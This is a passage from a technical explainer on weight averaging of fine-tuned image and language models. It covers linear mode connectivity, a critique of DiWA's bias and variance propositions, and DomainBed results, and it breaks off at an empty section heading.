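Every model lies at the same distance $r$ from the centre, on what Jang and colleagues call a thin shell, and the deviations of any two models from the centre are at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the average of $M$ models is $r/\sqrt M$ from the centre.

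Jang and colleagues approximated the centre by the mean of all 50 models. The shifted accuracy in the table is an average over five test sets.

| Models averaged | Distance from the centre | ImageNet (%) | Shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.133 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 9.192 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 3 | 7.439 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| 5 | 5.633 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| 50 | about 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

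The measured distances shrink slightly faster than $1/\sqrt M$ because the stand-in for the centre includes the models being compared with it. This changes the expected squared distance to $r^2(1/M-1/50)$. With $r=13.27$, chosen to match the first row, the formula gives 9.19, 7.43 and 5.63 for the next three rows, almost exactly as measured.

Adding members doesn't shrink the locality term. By the same geometry, the distance from a member to the average of $M$ models is $r\sqrt{1-1/M}$, which grows from 9.4 for two models to 12.9 for twenty.

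Jang and colleagues argue that accuracy improves because the weights are closer to the centre. In support, they added random noise to the central weights, matching its size in each layer to the spread of the fine-tuned models. The resulting networks performed comparably to fine-tuned and averaged models, and did better the closer they were to the centre. But the squared distance from the centre and the variance part of an ensemble's error both shrink as $1/M$, so we can't tell from the table alone which of them explains the improvement.

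They also use the geometry to save training runs. Given only two fine-tuned models, the point closest to the centre in the plane through them and the pretrained model is a mixture of their average and the pretrained weights. The average's share is

$$\frac{2\cos\theta}{1+\cos\theta},$$

so at an angle of 60° the mixture is two thirds fine-tuned and one third pretrained. The formula is only as good as the assumption of constant distances and angles. Jang and colleagues confirmed this for various ways of fine-tuning CLIP and conjecture that it holds more widely. It is less likely to hold for members with different hyperparameters, because a higher learning rate generally takes a model further from its starting point.

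### Models with a shared start and a barrier between them

Fine-tuning from one pretrained network doesn't always produce connected models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found counterexamples among text classifiers based on the pretrained language model BERT. In one task, MNLI, the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first. A classifier can take the shortcut of answering yes whenever the two sentences use the same words, but this gives the wrong answer for "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse". Some classifiers relied on this shortcut much more than others, although they differed only in their random seed.

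Juneja and colleagues selected the five classifiers that did best and the five that did worst on a test designed to expose the shortcut. Models within each group were well connected, but there were barriers between the groups, even for the loss on ordinary MNLI data. The same kind of clusters appeared on a paraphrase task. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, models outside the main cluster were extremely rare. More training didn't generally remove the division. On the paraphrase task, it moved some models near the boundary toward the larger cluster, while models near the centre of either cluster settled further into it.

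Models from different clusters make different mistakes on unfamiliar sentences, so an ensemble could benefit from combining them. Averaging their weights, however, may produce a model with high loss because of the barrier between the clusters. Developers can detect these barriers with ordinary validation data, without any labels from the target distribution.

Juneja and colleagues' result doesn't contradict DiWA's full recipe. The seed determined both the initial classifier and the data order, so the models didn't have the shared classifier that Ramé and colleagues require. The main comparison doesn't show whether a shared classifier would have removed the barriers.

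Their results also show a limit to checking members in pairs. Even among three models from the same cluster, the loss was somewhat higher in the middle of the triangle between them. An average of twenty members lies in the middle of all twenty, so low loss along every line between two members doesn't guarantee low loss at the average. Greedy selection avoids this by testing the average after each addition.

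### Matching the hidden units of separate networks

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes two common ways to get linear connectivity, which are sharing the early part of training and rearranging one network's units to match the other's. Networks from separate random starts need rearranging because their corresponding units usually sit in different positions. For example, the two-unit networks described earlier both computed $x$ but averaged to zero. Swapping the two units in one network makes its weights identical to the other's, so their average also computes $x$.

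Git Re-Basin, a family of algorithms by Ainsworth and colleagues, searches for such a rearrangement in real networks. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report in *BUMP* that it originally removed the barrier only in networks that had a particular kind of normalization and were 16 to 32 times the usual width, though later work extended it to other kinds of normalization. Fine-tuned models normally don't need rearranging. When Juneja and colleagues applied Git Re-Basin's methods to the BERT classifiers, the best arrangement they found was the one the models already had, so the barriers between those classifiers probably don't come from misplaced units.

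Transformers need more than reordering, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also accounts for other weight changes that preserve the network's function, such as rotations of its internal representations. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports linear connectivity between large, separately pretrained models. Its results differed between the Pythia and OLMo families of language models, which the paper takes as a sign that training data, initialization and optimization matter as well as size.

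Matched networks are also a real example of low loss without agreement with the ensemble. Kiss and colleagues matched pairs of ResNet-20 networks of 16 times the usual width on CIFAR-10. Moving one network's weights 10% of the way toward its partner's raised its accuracy by an average of 0.18 points. The same move toward an unmatched partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and a move in a random direction had almost no effect. Accuracy fell again toward the midpoint, so an equal average wasn't the best mixture.

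They then combined weight mixing with an ensemble that averages logits, which consistently beat the ordinary logit ensemble of the original pair. If mixing weights gave the same logits as mixing the networks' logits directly, an ensemble of weight mixtures would be just another logit mixture of the two original networks. The improvement suggests that weight mixing has an effect that logit mixing doesn't, even between networks that are connected well enough to average.

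## Which distribution shifts can averaging correct?

Averaging divides the members' variance by $M$ and leaves their bias unchanged, so how much it helps under a distribution shift depends on which of the two the shift increases. According to Ramé and colleagues, correlation shift increases bias and diversity shift increases variance. If so, averaging helps with new kinds of input (diversity shift) but not with shortcuts that stop working (correlation shift). Their paper supports the claims about bias and variance with separate propositions, but the proof about variance has much weaker foundations.

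### Where bias comes from

For an input $x$, let $f_S(x)$ be the correct output in the source distribution and $f_T(x)$ the correct output in the target distribution. As before, $\bar f(x)$ is the average prediction over learning procedures. Let $\mathcal X_S$ and $\mathcal X_T$ be the sets of inputs that can occur in the two distributions. For an input that belongs to both sets,

$$f_T-\bar f=(f_T-f_S)+(f_S-\bar f).$$

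The first bracket is the change in the correct output, and the second is the bias the models already have on the source distribution. Squaring this sum gives the square of each bracket plus a cross term, $2(f_T-f_S)(f_S-\bar f)$.

Ramé and colleagues assume that the source bias is at most some small $\epsilon$ at every input in $\mathcal X_S$. The square of the second bracket is then at most $\epsilon^2$. The cross term is at most a constant times $\epsilon$, provided that $f_T-f_S$ is bounded. Averaging over all target inputs gives their Proposition 2:

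$$\mathbb E_{p_T}[\text{bias}^2]=\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal X_T\cap\mathcal X_S}(f_T-f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{correlation shift}}+\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal X_T\setminus\mathcal X_S}(f_T-\bar f)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{support mismatch}}+O(\epsilon).$$

The number of members appears nowhere in this formula, so adding more of them can't reduce either term.

The assumption of a small source bias has to hold at every possible source input, including rare ones, so a good validation score isn't enough to establish it. Ramé and colleagues consider the assumption realistic for a large network with well-chosen training settings and a large, representative dataset. But suppose 1% of the cows in a training set stand on beaches, and the fine-tuned models classify nearly all of these cows as camels. The average source bias is still small, but the bias is large on a target distribution that consists mainly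 of cows on beaches. The correlation-shift term is zero because the correct labels haven't changed, so the error comes from the source bias that the assumption treats as negligible.

Under Ye and colleagues' feature-based definition, this error would instead count as correlation shift. Either way, averaging can't remove it if all the members have learned the shortcut.

### New kinds of input can raise bias too

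Support mismatch is a change in the inputs, so diversity shift can increase bias as well as variance. When a model is trained on the photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS and tested on the sketches, almost every test image lies outside $\mathcal X_S$. Under Proposition 2, all the bias then comes from support mismatch, but the proposition gives no bound on its size. Ramé and colleagues cite a proof that this error is irreducible in general, because the source data don't determine the labels of inputs that never occur in them. They suggest reducing it with a pretrained encoder that represents photographs and sketches similarly.

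Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained ResNets on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated variance from the differences between their predictions. On corrupted test images, most of the drop in accuracy came from increased bias, and variance rose relatively little. Each network in a pair had its own training images, a source of variation that most averaged fine-tuned models lack. The balance could still be different for pretrained networks, whose features may already cope with some of the corruptions.

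Theory also gives no reason to expect bias to stay constant when only the inputs change. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) derives separate bias and variance terms for a model that learns only a linear layer on top of random features. The bias can rise as the model gets larger for some input shifts.

### How distance from the training data enters the variance

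Proposition 3, about variance, assumes that the network is in the kernel regime, where it behaves as if its output were linear in its weights. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define this by two properties. Each training step changes the output by approximately the gradient times the change in weights, and the gradient stays approximately the same as before training. The neural tangent kernel then measures the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their gradients at the initial weights $\theta_0$:

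$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x,\theta_0)^\top\nabla f(x',\theta_0).$$

When this similarity is high, a training step that raises the output for $x'$ also raises it for $x$.

Ramé and colleagues combine this kernel with the variance formula for a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. Before any training data are available, the value at $x$ has variance $K(x,x)$. Given the values at the training inputs $X$, the variance falls to

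$$\text{var}(x)=K(x,x)-K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x).$$

Suppose there is only one training input, $K(x,x)=1$ for every input, and the test input has similarity $s$ to the training input. The formula then gives a variance of $1-s^2$, which is 0.19 when $s=0.9$ and 0.91 when $s=0.3$. The variance is higher when the test input is less similar to the training input because the training data then constrain the prediction less.

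With $n_S$ training inputs, the formula requires the inverse of an $n_S\times n_S$ matrix. Ramé and colleagues simplify it by assuming that every training input has the same value $K(x_i,x_i)=\lambda_S$ and that the similarity between different training inputs is at most a small $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon=0$, the matrix is $\lambda_S$ times the identity, so

$$\text{var}(x)=K(x,x)-\frac1{\lambda_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S}K(x,x_i)^2.$$

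Let $\lambda_T$ be the mean of $K(x,x)$ over the test inputs, and let $C$ be the mean squared similarity between a training input and a test input. The mean variance is then $\lambda_T-n_SC/\lambda_S$.

The last step expresses $C$ through the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of inputs. With $K^2$ as its kernel, the squared MMD is the mean squared similarity within the training set, plus the mean squared similarity $\beta_T$ within the test set, minus $2C$. The training set's part is zero by assumption, so $C=(\beta_T-\text{MMD}^2)/2$. Substituting this, and allowing a small nonzero $\epsilon$, gives Proposition 3:

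$$\mathbb E_{x\in X_T}[\text{var}(x)]=\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\text{MMD}^2+\lambda_T-\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\beta_T+O(\epsilon).$$

For a fixed test set, the variance increases with the MMD between the training and test sets. Comparing different test sets is less straightforward, because $\beta_T$ also appears inside the MMD and cancels out of the variance. A set of nearly identical sketches has a high $\beta_T$ and therefore a larger MMD than a varied set with the same $C$ and $\lambda_T$, but the two sets have the same mean variance. It is safer to use $C$ and $\lambda_T$ directly when comparing the variance on photographs and sketches.

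### What varies between the members?

In their proof, Ramé and colleagues fix the training data and the initialization, then apply the Gaussian-process formula to everything else that varies between runs. This is a problem because, in the kernel regime, the randomness in that formula normally comes from the initialization.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the final prediction of an infinitely wide network that trains to convergence on squared error:

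$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

Here $f_0$ is the network's output before training and $Y$ contains the training labels. If the data and the initialization are fixed, the right-hand side is constant, so the variance is zero.

Random initial weights make $f_0$ vary, but even this doesn't generally produce the Gaussian-process formula. With one training input, the final prediction is $f_0(x)+s\,(y-f_0(x_1))$. If the initial outputs at $x$ and $x_1$ have variance 1 and correlation $r$, the variance of this prediction is

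$$1-2rs+s^2,$$

which equals $1-s^2$ only if $r=s$ or $s=0$. In an ordinary wide network, the initial outputs follow a different kernel from $K$, so $r$ and $s$ generally differ. He and colleagues obtain the Gaussian-process formula by adding a random function, which training doesn't change, to each network. DiWA has no such step.

In DiWA's recommended recipe, all the members start from the same weights and so have the same $f_0$. They differ in how they train from there, for example in batch order and learning rate. To see what these differences do in the kernel regime, take plain gradient descent. As Malladi and colleagues explain, each step changes the output at $x$ by a multiple of the similarity between $x$ and the current training input. Adding up the steps gives

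$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

where only the coefficients $a_i$ can differ between runs on the same training inputs. With one training input, the variance is $s^2\,\text{Var}(a)$. A similarity of 0.9 gives $0.81\,\text{Var}(a)$, and a similarity of 0.3 gives only $0.09\,\text{Var}(a)$. This is the opposite of what Proposition 3 predicts. An input with no similarity to any training input keeps its initial prediction in every run, so its variance is zero. (Weight decay and dropout can add variation that this simple update rule leaves out.)

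The proof applies to networks whose initial functions vary as the Gaussian process requires. DiWA's members are a different collection of networks, so the proof doesn't show that diversity shift increases the variance among them. They may still vary more on unfamiliar data, but the explanation would then probably involve changes in their features during fine-tuning, which the kernel regime excludes.

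Some evidence suggests that separate training runs differ more under distribution shift. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that the true error rate of standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks has a standard deviation of only about 0.03 percentage points between runs when the test data come from the training distribution. It reports larger variation under distribution shift but does not explain why. However, error rates can vary more even when individual predictions do not. On CIFAR-10, the paper found that an error on one image has almost no effect on the chance of errors on others, so differences between runs largely cancel out over the test set. If a shift made a network's errors more likely to occur together, these differences would cancel out less.

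### Does fine-tuning stay in the kernel regime?

Malladi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with its kernel approximation on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel method when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, for example by adding "This is [MASK]" to a review and comparing the scores for "great" and "terrible". The pretrained model has already been trained to fill in words, so it may need to change very little. Their theory requires a sufficiently wide pretrained network to solve the task almost perfectly before fine-tuning begins. A network with a randomly initialized classifier can't meet this condition, so the theory doesn't apply to one of DiWA's two initializations.

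The other method is to train the classifier before fine-tuning the whole network, which comes closer to meeting the condition. But Malladi and colleagues also trained the classifier first in their standard fine-tuning experiments, and the kernel performed well only with the fill-in-the-blank version. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a stronger case for the kernel view, arguing that regularized fine-tuning is in the linearized regime. That argument depends on the regularization, so it doesn't establish that DiWA's image models behave the same way.

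Malladi and colleagues cite an earlier study of image recognition in which the kernel's accuracy was within six percentage points of real fine-tuning on several tasks. That approximation is good enough for many purposes, but its error can be larger than the gain from averaging. Across the five real-image DomainBed datasets, averaging 20 models improved accuracy by only 2.2 points over a single selected model (from 64.6% to 66.8%).

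Ramé and colleagues' own results also show that their networks weren't exactly linear, because the averaged models and the ensembles differed in accuracy.

### How similar are the training images?

Proposition 3 also assumes that training images have almost no similarity to each other. Ramé and colleagues point to measurements that support this at initialization, but they acknowledge that by the end of training the kernel is closer to block-diagonal, meaning that inputs form groups with high similarity within each group. This change is also a problem for the kernel assumption, because similarities shouldn't change during training in the kernel regime.

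The assumption becomes stricter as the dataset grows, because the proof bounds the combined effect of the similarities by $n_S\epsilon$, which must be small compared with $\lambda_S$. With 10,000 training images and $\lambda_S=1$, the similarities must be well below 0.0001. The bound may be too pessimistic, since similarities of mixed signs could partly cancel, but images of the same kind of object are likely to have many positive similarities.

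Ignoring the similarities between training inputs can produce a negative variance, which is impossible. If two training inputs and one test input each have similarity 0.8 to the other two and 1 to themselves, the full Gaussian-process formula gives a variance of 0.29, but the simplified formula gives $1-0.64-0.64=-0.28$. The simplified formula counts the second training input as entirely new information, even though the first already provides most of that information.

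Ramé and colleagues sketch a workaround that keeps only one training input from each group. The variance with this smaller dataset is an upper bound on the variance with the full one, since extra training data can't increase the variance of a Gaussian process. But the variance itself need not rise with distance just because its upper bound does. The assumption about dissimilar images is still a less serious problem than the initialization, because the full formula can handle similar images without that assumption.

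### The Colored MNIST test

Ramé and colleagues tested the claim about correlation shift on Colored MNIST, which has no support mismatch because the same colours and digits occur in every domain. According to *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), digits below five get one label and the rest get the other, and a random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so the shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time. The colour depends on the resulting label and matches it 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the domain.

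When the last of these domains is the target, colour matches the label 85% of the time in the training data, so it predicts the label better than shape does. A model that uses only colour is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate on the target. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the average prediction equals the source probability of label 1, the correlation-shift term in Proposition 2 is about 0.41, whereas always predicting 0.5 would give a squared bias of 0.17.

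The table gives accuracies in percent. IRM (invariant risk minimization) trains a model to learn features that support the same classifier in every training domain, and Fishr encourages the variance of the gradients to be similar across domains. The last column gives the mean for models selected on data from the target domain, and the other columns use models selected on data from the training domains.

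| Method | 90% match | 80% match | 10% match | Mean | Mean, target selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Average of 20 | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Greedy average | 71.3 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 | 67.7 |
| Fishr | 72.3 | 73.5 | 10.1 | 52.0 | 68.8 |

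Distance between the members' weights can't explain the failure in the 10% domain, because the weight average does no worse there than the ensemble, which has no locality error. The ensemble's accuracy is 9.9%, about what a model would get by relying on colour alone. The members have all learned this shortcut, and averaging their predictions doesn't correct it.

The weight average falls behind the ensemble mainly in the 90% domain, by 1.9 points. Colour isn't a useful shortcut in that case, because it matches the label only 45% of the time in the combined training data. The loss probably comes from members whose weights are too far apart. Ramé and colleagues used a small convolutional network here instead of the pretrained ResNet-50 from their other experiments, so the members lacked the shared pretraining that usually makes averaging safe. The 0.5-point difference between the two overall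 means therefore comes from averaging weights and has little to do with correlation shift.

IRM and Fishr have a large advantage only when the experimenter can use target data to choose a model. With training-domain selection, both reach 52.0%, barely above a single model. Target labels can't improve a uniform average, which involves no selection. Greedy selection can use them and reached 55.7%, the same as the best single model. Some training methods can produce a much less biased model, but finding it required target data, which the standard DomainBed protocol doesn't allow for model selection.

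Averaging can lower squared error even when variance does not dominate. Lemma 3 contains no bias term, so averaging twenty members in the earlier numerical example would still lower the error by 0.057 if the squared bias were 1 instead of 0.04. Ramé and colleagues' conclusion that averaging succeeds when variance dominates, which *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) repeats in a study of merged language models, is therefore too strong a condition for squared error. However, a large bias makes the reduction a small share of the total error. It can also keep accuracy from improving, because a prediction closer to the members' mean is still wrong if the mean favours the wrong class.

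### Shortcuts in pretrained models

A shortcut raises the bias most when every member learns it. Suppose that relying on a shortcut changes the output by 1 in the wrong direction, and that each run learns it independently with probability $q$. The bias is $q$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$. If $q=1$, the squared error is 1 for any number of members. If $q=0.1$, a single model has an expected squared error of 0.1, while a very large ensemble has an error of 0.01. Correlation shift can therefore also increase variance when different members learn different shortcuts, a case central to Lin and colleagues' theory.

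Experiments with pretrained language models fit this distinction. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) combined the weights of fine-tuned models and studied the effect on shortcuts, social biases and memorized training data. Merging strengthened knowledge that the models shared and usually removed knowledge that they didn't share. They propose merging as a way to reduce unwanted biases, but by this pattern it would strengthen a shortcut common to all the models, and models trained on the same dataset are likely to have shortcuts in common.

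Reducing a shared bias generally takes different data or a different training method. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrains only the final layer, using data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class. On a five-class version of Colored MNIST, this gave good accuracy on the worst-performing combination of class and colour, even when the original network had scored 0% on it. The original network had evidently learned useful features of the digits' shapes, although its final layer relied on colour.

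Ramé and colleagues tried the same remedy on OfficeHome, where the shift is mainly in the inputs. Retraining the final layer on 20% of the artworks, with their labels, raised a single model's accuracy from 62.9% to 68.0% and that of an average of 20 models from 67.3% to 70.4%. With 80% of the artworks, the accuracies were 74.7% and 78.1%. Averaging still helped after retraining, but a single retrained model did better than the averaged model without retraining.

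## How much does diversity among the models help?

A developer who can't change the data or the pretrained network has little control over the bias and variance of fine-tuned models under a distribution shift. The covariance is easier to influence. To lower it, DiWA averages models from separate training runs instead of checkpoints from one run.

Checkpoints from one run differ only in the number of training steps. DiWA runs each have a separately drawn learning rate, dropout rate and weight decay, and they differ in the order of the images and in the random crops and colour changes applied to them. The number of steps also varies, because DiWA takes the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy from each run.

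The earlier numerical example shows how diversity can help. Its squared bias was 0.04, its variance 0.09 and its covariance 0.03, which came from the shared data and pretrained network. Suppose differences between runs contribute another 0.05 of the variance and the choice of checkpoint contributes the remaining 0.01. Twenty checkpoints from one run then have a covariance of 0.08, and their ensemble has an expected error of about 0.12, only slightly below the 0.13 of a single model. With twenty separate runs, the covariance is 0.03 and the expected error is 0.073.

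Widening the range of hyperparameters mainly raises the variance. It doesn't lower the covariance in the same way, because two runs from one search already draw their settings independently. If the bias and covariance stay the same, a higher variance makes the ensemble slightly worse. Very wide ranges also produce weights that no longer average well. DiWA's mild ranges allow only 18 combinations (three learning rates, three dropout rates and two weight decays). Twenty random draws cover about 12 of them on average, so some runs differ only in data order and other randomness.

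### Counting different and shared mistakes

Ramé and colleagues measure diversity by comparing the mistakes of two models on the test data:

$$\text{ratio-error}=\frac{N_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{simul}}},$$

where $N_{\text{diff}}$ is the number of inputs that only one of the two models gets wrong and $N_{\text{simul}}$ is the number that both get wrong. For more than two models, they average the ratio over all pairs. Suppose two models each misclassify 350 of 1,000 images. If they share 250 of these mistakes, each also has 100 of its own, and the ratio is 200/250, or 0.8. If they share only 200, it is 300/200, or 1.5.

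This ratio differs from the covariance in the decomposition because it depends on which predictions are correct. The covariance compares predictions with their average over learning procedures, which requires no labels. If the average prediction for a drawing is far from the right answer, nearly every model will get that drawing wrong, even if the covariance is zero. The bias then lowers the ratio by producing shared mistakes.

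The ratio also depends on accuracy. For two models that each have error rate $e$ and make mistakes independently, it is $2(1-e)/e$, which is 3.7 at an error rate of 35% and 18 at 10%. A higher ratio can therefore result from more accurate models rather than less related errors.

Ramé and colleagues did not estimate the four terms. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* did part of this by estimating a merged network's bias and total variance. DiWA's experiments could have allowed fuller estimates. With twenty runs on the same data, the distance from their mean prediction to the label estimates the bias, the spread around that mean estimates the variance, and the difference in squared error between the averaged model and the ensemble estimates the locality term. However, the bias estimate would include any error the runs share. Separating the covariance from the bias would require repeating the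 experiment with new datasets and pretrained networks.

### One run or many?

Ramé and colleagues ran their main diversity experiments on the same OfficeHome test on artworks that they used for their comparison with ensembles. They averaged the weights of two to nine models, taken either from one run or from separate runs, and measured how much the averaged model improved on the mean accuracy of its members.

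Groups of models with a higher ratio of different to shared mistakes gained more accuracy from averaging. With nine models, the accuracy gain rose by 0.297 per unit of the ratio. Accuracy presumably runs from 0 to 1, so an increase of 0.1 in the ratio went with an extra gain of about 3 percentage points. The slope was steeper for larger groups. The decomposition predicts this, because it multiplies the benefit of averaging $M$ models by $(M-1)/M$, which rises from 0.5 for two models to 0.89 for nine. A second measure of diversity, based on the models' internal features, gave the same pattern.

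Some of this relationship could arise without any benefit from diversity. Suppose model A misclassifies 35 of 100 images, and model B misclassifies the same 35 and 15 more. The ratio of unshared to shared errors is 15/35, or 0.43. If averaging their weights produces a model as accurate as A, it beats the mean accuracy of A and B by 7.5 percentage points, even though B has contributed nothing. Adding a poor model can therefore raise both the ratio and the measured gain.

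Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing the accuracy of the final models. Ramé and colleagues took 60 models from separate runs and 60 checkpoints from one good run, ranked each set by validation accuracy, and averaged the top $M$ for every $M$ from 1 to 60. Both averages started at the same accuracy and improved as $M$ grew, but the average from separate runs gradually became the more accurate of the two. This is better evidence for separate runs, though sixty runs take sixty times as much training as one.

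In a comparison with equal training budgets, the single model with the best validation accuracy from a search of 20 runs scored 62.9% on the artworks. Averaging weights along that model's run gave 65.0%, and averaging all 20 runs gave 67.3%, so averaging within one run achieved nearly half the improvement.

### Mixing training objectives

Runs can also differ in what they optimize. Besides ordinary training, Ramé and colleagues used Interdomain Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, and CORAL, which encourages features to have similar variances and covariances in every domain. Pairs of models trained with different objectives were more diverse than pairs trained with the same one, especially in their features. The table gives percent accuracy on OfficeHome's artworks.

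| Objectives | Selected single model | Average along one run | Average of 20 | Average of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.9 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Mixup | 63.1 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 64.4 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary and Mixup | – | – | 67.9 | 68.9 |
| Ordinary and CORAL | – | – | 68.1 | 68.7 |
| All three | – | – | 68.4 | 69.1 |

With 60 models, switching from ordinary training to all three objectives raised accuracy from 67.7% to 69.1%. Mixup alone reached 68.4%, half of that gain, so the remaining 0.7 points are a fairer estimate of the benefit of mixing objectives. The averages of 60 models have no error bars. With 20 models, using all three objectives beat Mixup alone by 0.6 points, and the standard deviations were 0.4 and 0.6.

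The improvement may come from lower bias as well as lower covariance. Models trained with different objectives can have different average predictions, so their biases may partly cancel. This is the exception to the rule that averaging leaves bias unchanged.

### Scores across DomainBed

The table shows mean accuracy in percent over the five real-image DomainBed datasets. All results use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. A linear probe is a classifier layer trained on its own before the rest of the network.

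| Method | Random classifier start | Linear-probe start |
|---|---|---|
| Selected single model | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Average along one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Greedy average of up to 20 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Uniform average of 20 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Uniform average of 60 | 67.1 | 68.0 |

DiWA's best result, 68.0%, was 1.1 points above the previous record, SWAD's published score of 66.9%. But SWAD started from a randomly initialized classifier. With that start, DiWA scored 66.8% with 20 models and 67.1% with 60, so most of its lead over SWAD depended on the linear probe. The selected single model also gained one point from the probe.

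Averaging along one run accounts for much of the improvement here too. With the linear probe, it improved on the selected single model by 1.5 points, and averaging 20 separate runs added another 0.5. The additional gain came from PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. On VLCS and TerraIncognita, the two kinds of average differed by at most 0.1 points. Separate runs therefore give a modest advantage on this benchmark, smaller than the results on artworks alone would suggest.

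Besides including more models, the average of 60 has the advantage of drawing on more training data. It combines models from three random splits of the data, each of which sets aside a different 20% of the training domains' images for validation. The 20 models from one split train on only 80% of the images, but an image has less than a 1% chance of being set aside in all three splits, so the 60 models together train on nearly all of them.

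Ramé and colleagues attribute the improvement from 20 to 60 models mainly to the larger number of models, but the extra data may well have mattered more than the extra runs. With the linear probe, averages of 5, 20 and 60 models scored 67.1%, 67.6% and 68.0%. If accuracy improved in proportion to the fall in $1/M$, the gain from 5 to 20 models would imply a further gain of only 0.1 points at 60, whereas the observed gain was 0.4. However, accuracy needn't follow the squared-error formula that closely, and the score for 60 models has no error bar.

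Diversity can hurt weight averaging on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. When the classifier started from random weights, the uniform average of 20 models scored 48.9%, against 51.0% for the ensemble. Greedy selection raised the average to 50.5%, which supports the explanation that bad runs had pulled it down. Including all 60 models gave 49.0%. Adding more runs from the same search doesn't lower the share of bad ones. When the classifier started from the linear probe, the uniform average of 20 models scored 51.4% and beat the ensemble by 0.6 points.

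### Fine-tuning on other tasks first

DiWA's members must start from the same weights, which limits how different they can become. Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Model Ratatouille*, relaxed this condition by fine-tuning copies of the pretrained network on other tasks first. Their procedure is:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the pretrained network on each of several auxiliary tasks.
2. Replace each copy's classifier with the same linear probe, trained on the target task using the original pretrained features.
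3. Fine-tune every copy on the target task.
4. Average the resulting weights.

On DomainBed, the auxiliary tasks were the other four datasets. For example, for OfficeHome, four runs were first trained on PACS, four on VLCS, four on TerraIncognita and four on DomainNet, while the remaining four started directly from the ImageNet weights. The table compares the accuracy of this method, in percent, with that of ordinary fine-tuning. All results use 20 runs and a linear probe.

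| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected model, no auxiliary task | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Selected model, auxiliary tasks | 89.0 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 46.7 | 44.5 | 65.6 |
| Uniform average, no auxiliary task (DiWA) | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| Uniform average, auxiliary tasks (Ratatouille) | 89.5 | 78.5 | 73.1 | 51.8 | 47.5 | 68.1 |

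The auxiliary tasks didn't improve the selected single model on average, but they improved the weight-averaged model by 0.5 points. With 60 models the gain was 0.3 points (68.3% against 68.0%). The weight-averaged model was also less sensitive to an unsuitable auxiliary task. On TerraIncognita the selected model lost 3.7 points, while the weight-averaged model gained slightly.

To measure diversity, Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues used a different statistic. Let $a$ be the number of test images that both models classify correctly, $d$ the number that both get wrong, and $b$ and $c$ the numbers that only the first or only the second gets right. In its simplest form, the statistic is

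$$\text{q-diversity}=\frac{2bc}{ad+bc}.$$

If the mistakes are independent across the test set, $ad$ equals $bc$ and the q-diversity is 1 whatever the models' accuracy, which corrects one weakness of the ratio-error. Images that are hard for every model still lower the q-diversity, so it doesn't measure the covariance either.

On OfficeHome's artworks, a model that started from ImageNet and one with auxiliary training on DomainNet were more diverse than two models with the same history. The mixed pair also gave the most accurate two-model average, and larger averages did best when about half their members had the DomainNet training. If that training had merely produced better models, an average made up entirely of those models should have been the most accurate. The same pairs were less diverse on validation images from the training domains than on the artworks, which fits the claim that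 variance rises under diversity shift. The kernel argument gave little support for that claim.

But auxiliary datasets can also make the test domain more familiar. When PACS sketches are the hidden domain, four of the 20 runs have already trained on DomainNet, which contains sketches as well as paintings and clip art. The gains over DiWA were largest on PACS and OfficeHome, which have domains of this kind, and at most 0.4 points on the other three datasets. Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues showed that longer training on the target task didn't let DiWA catch up. This rules out training time as the explanation, but the content of the additional images could still explain the gains.

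### DomainBed in 2025 and 2026

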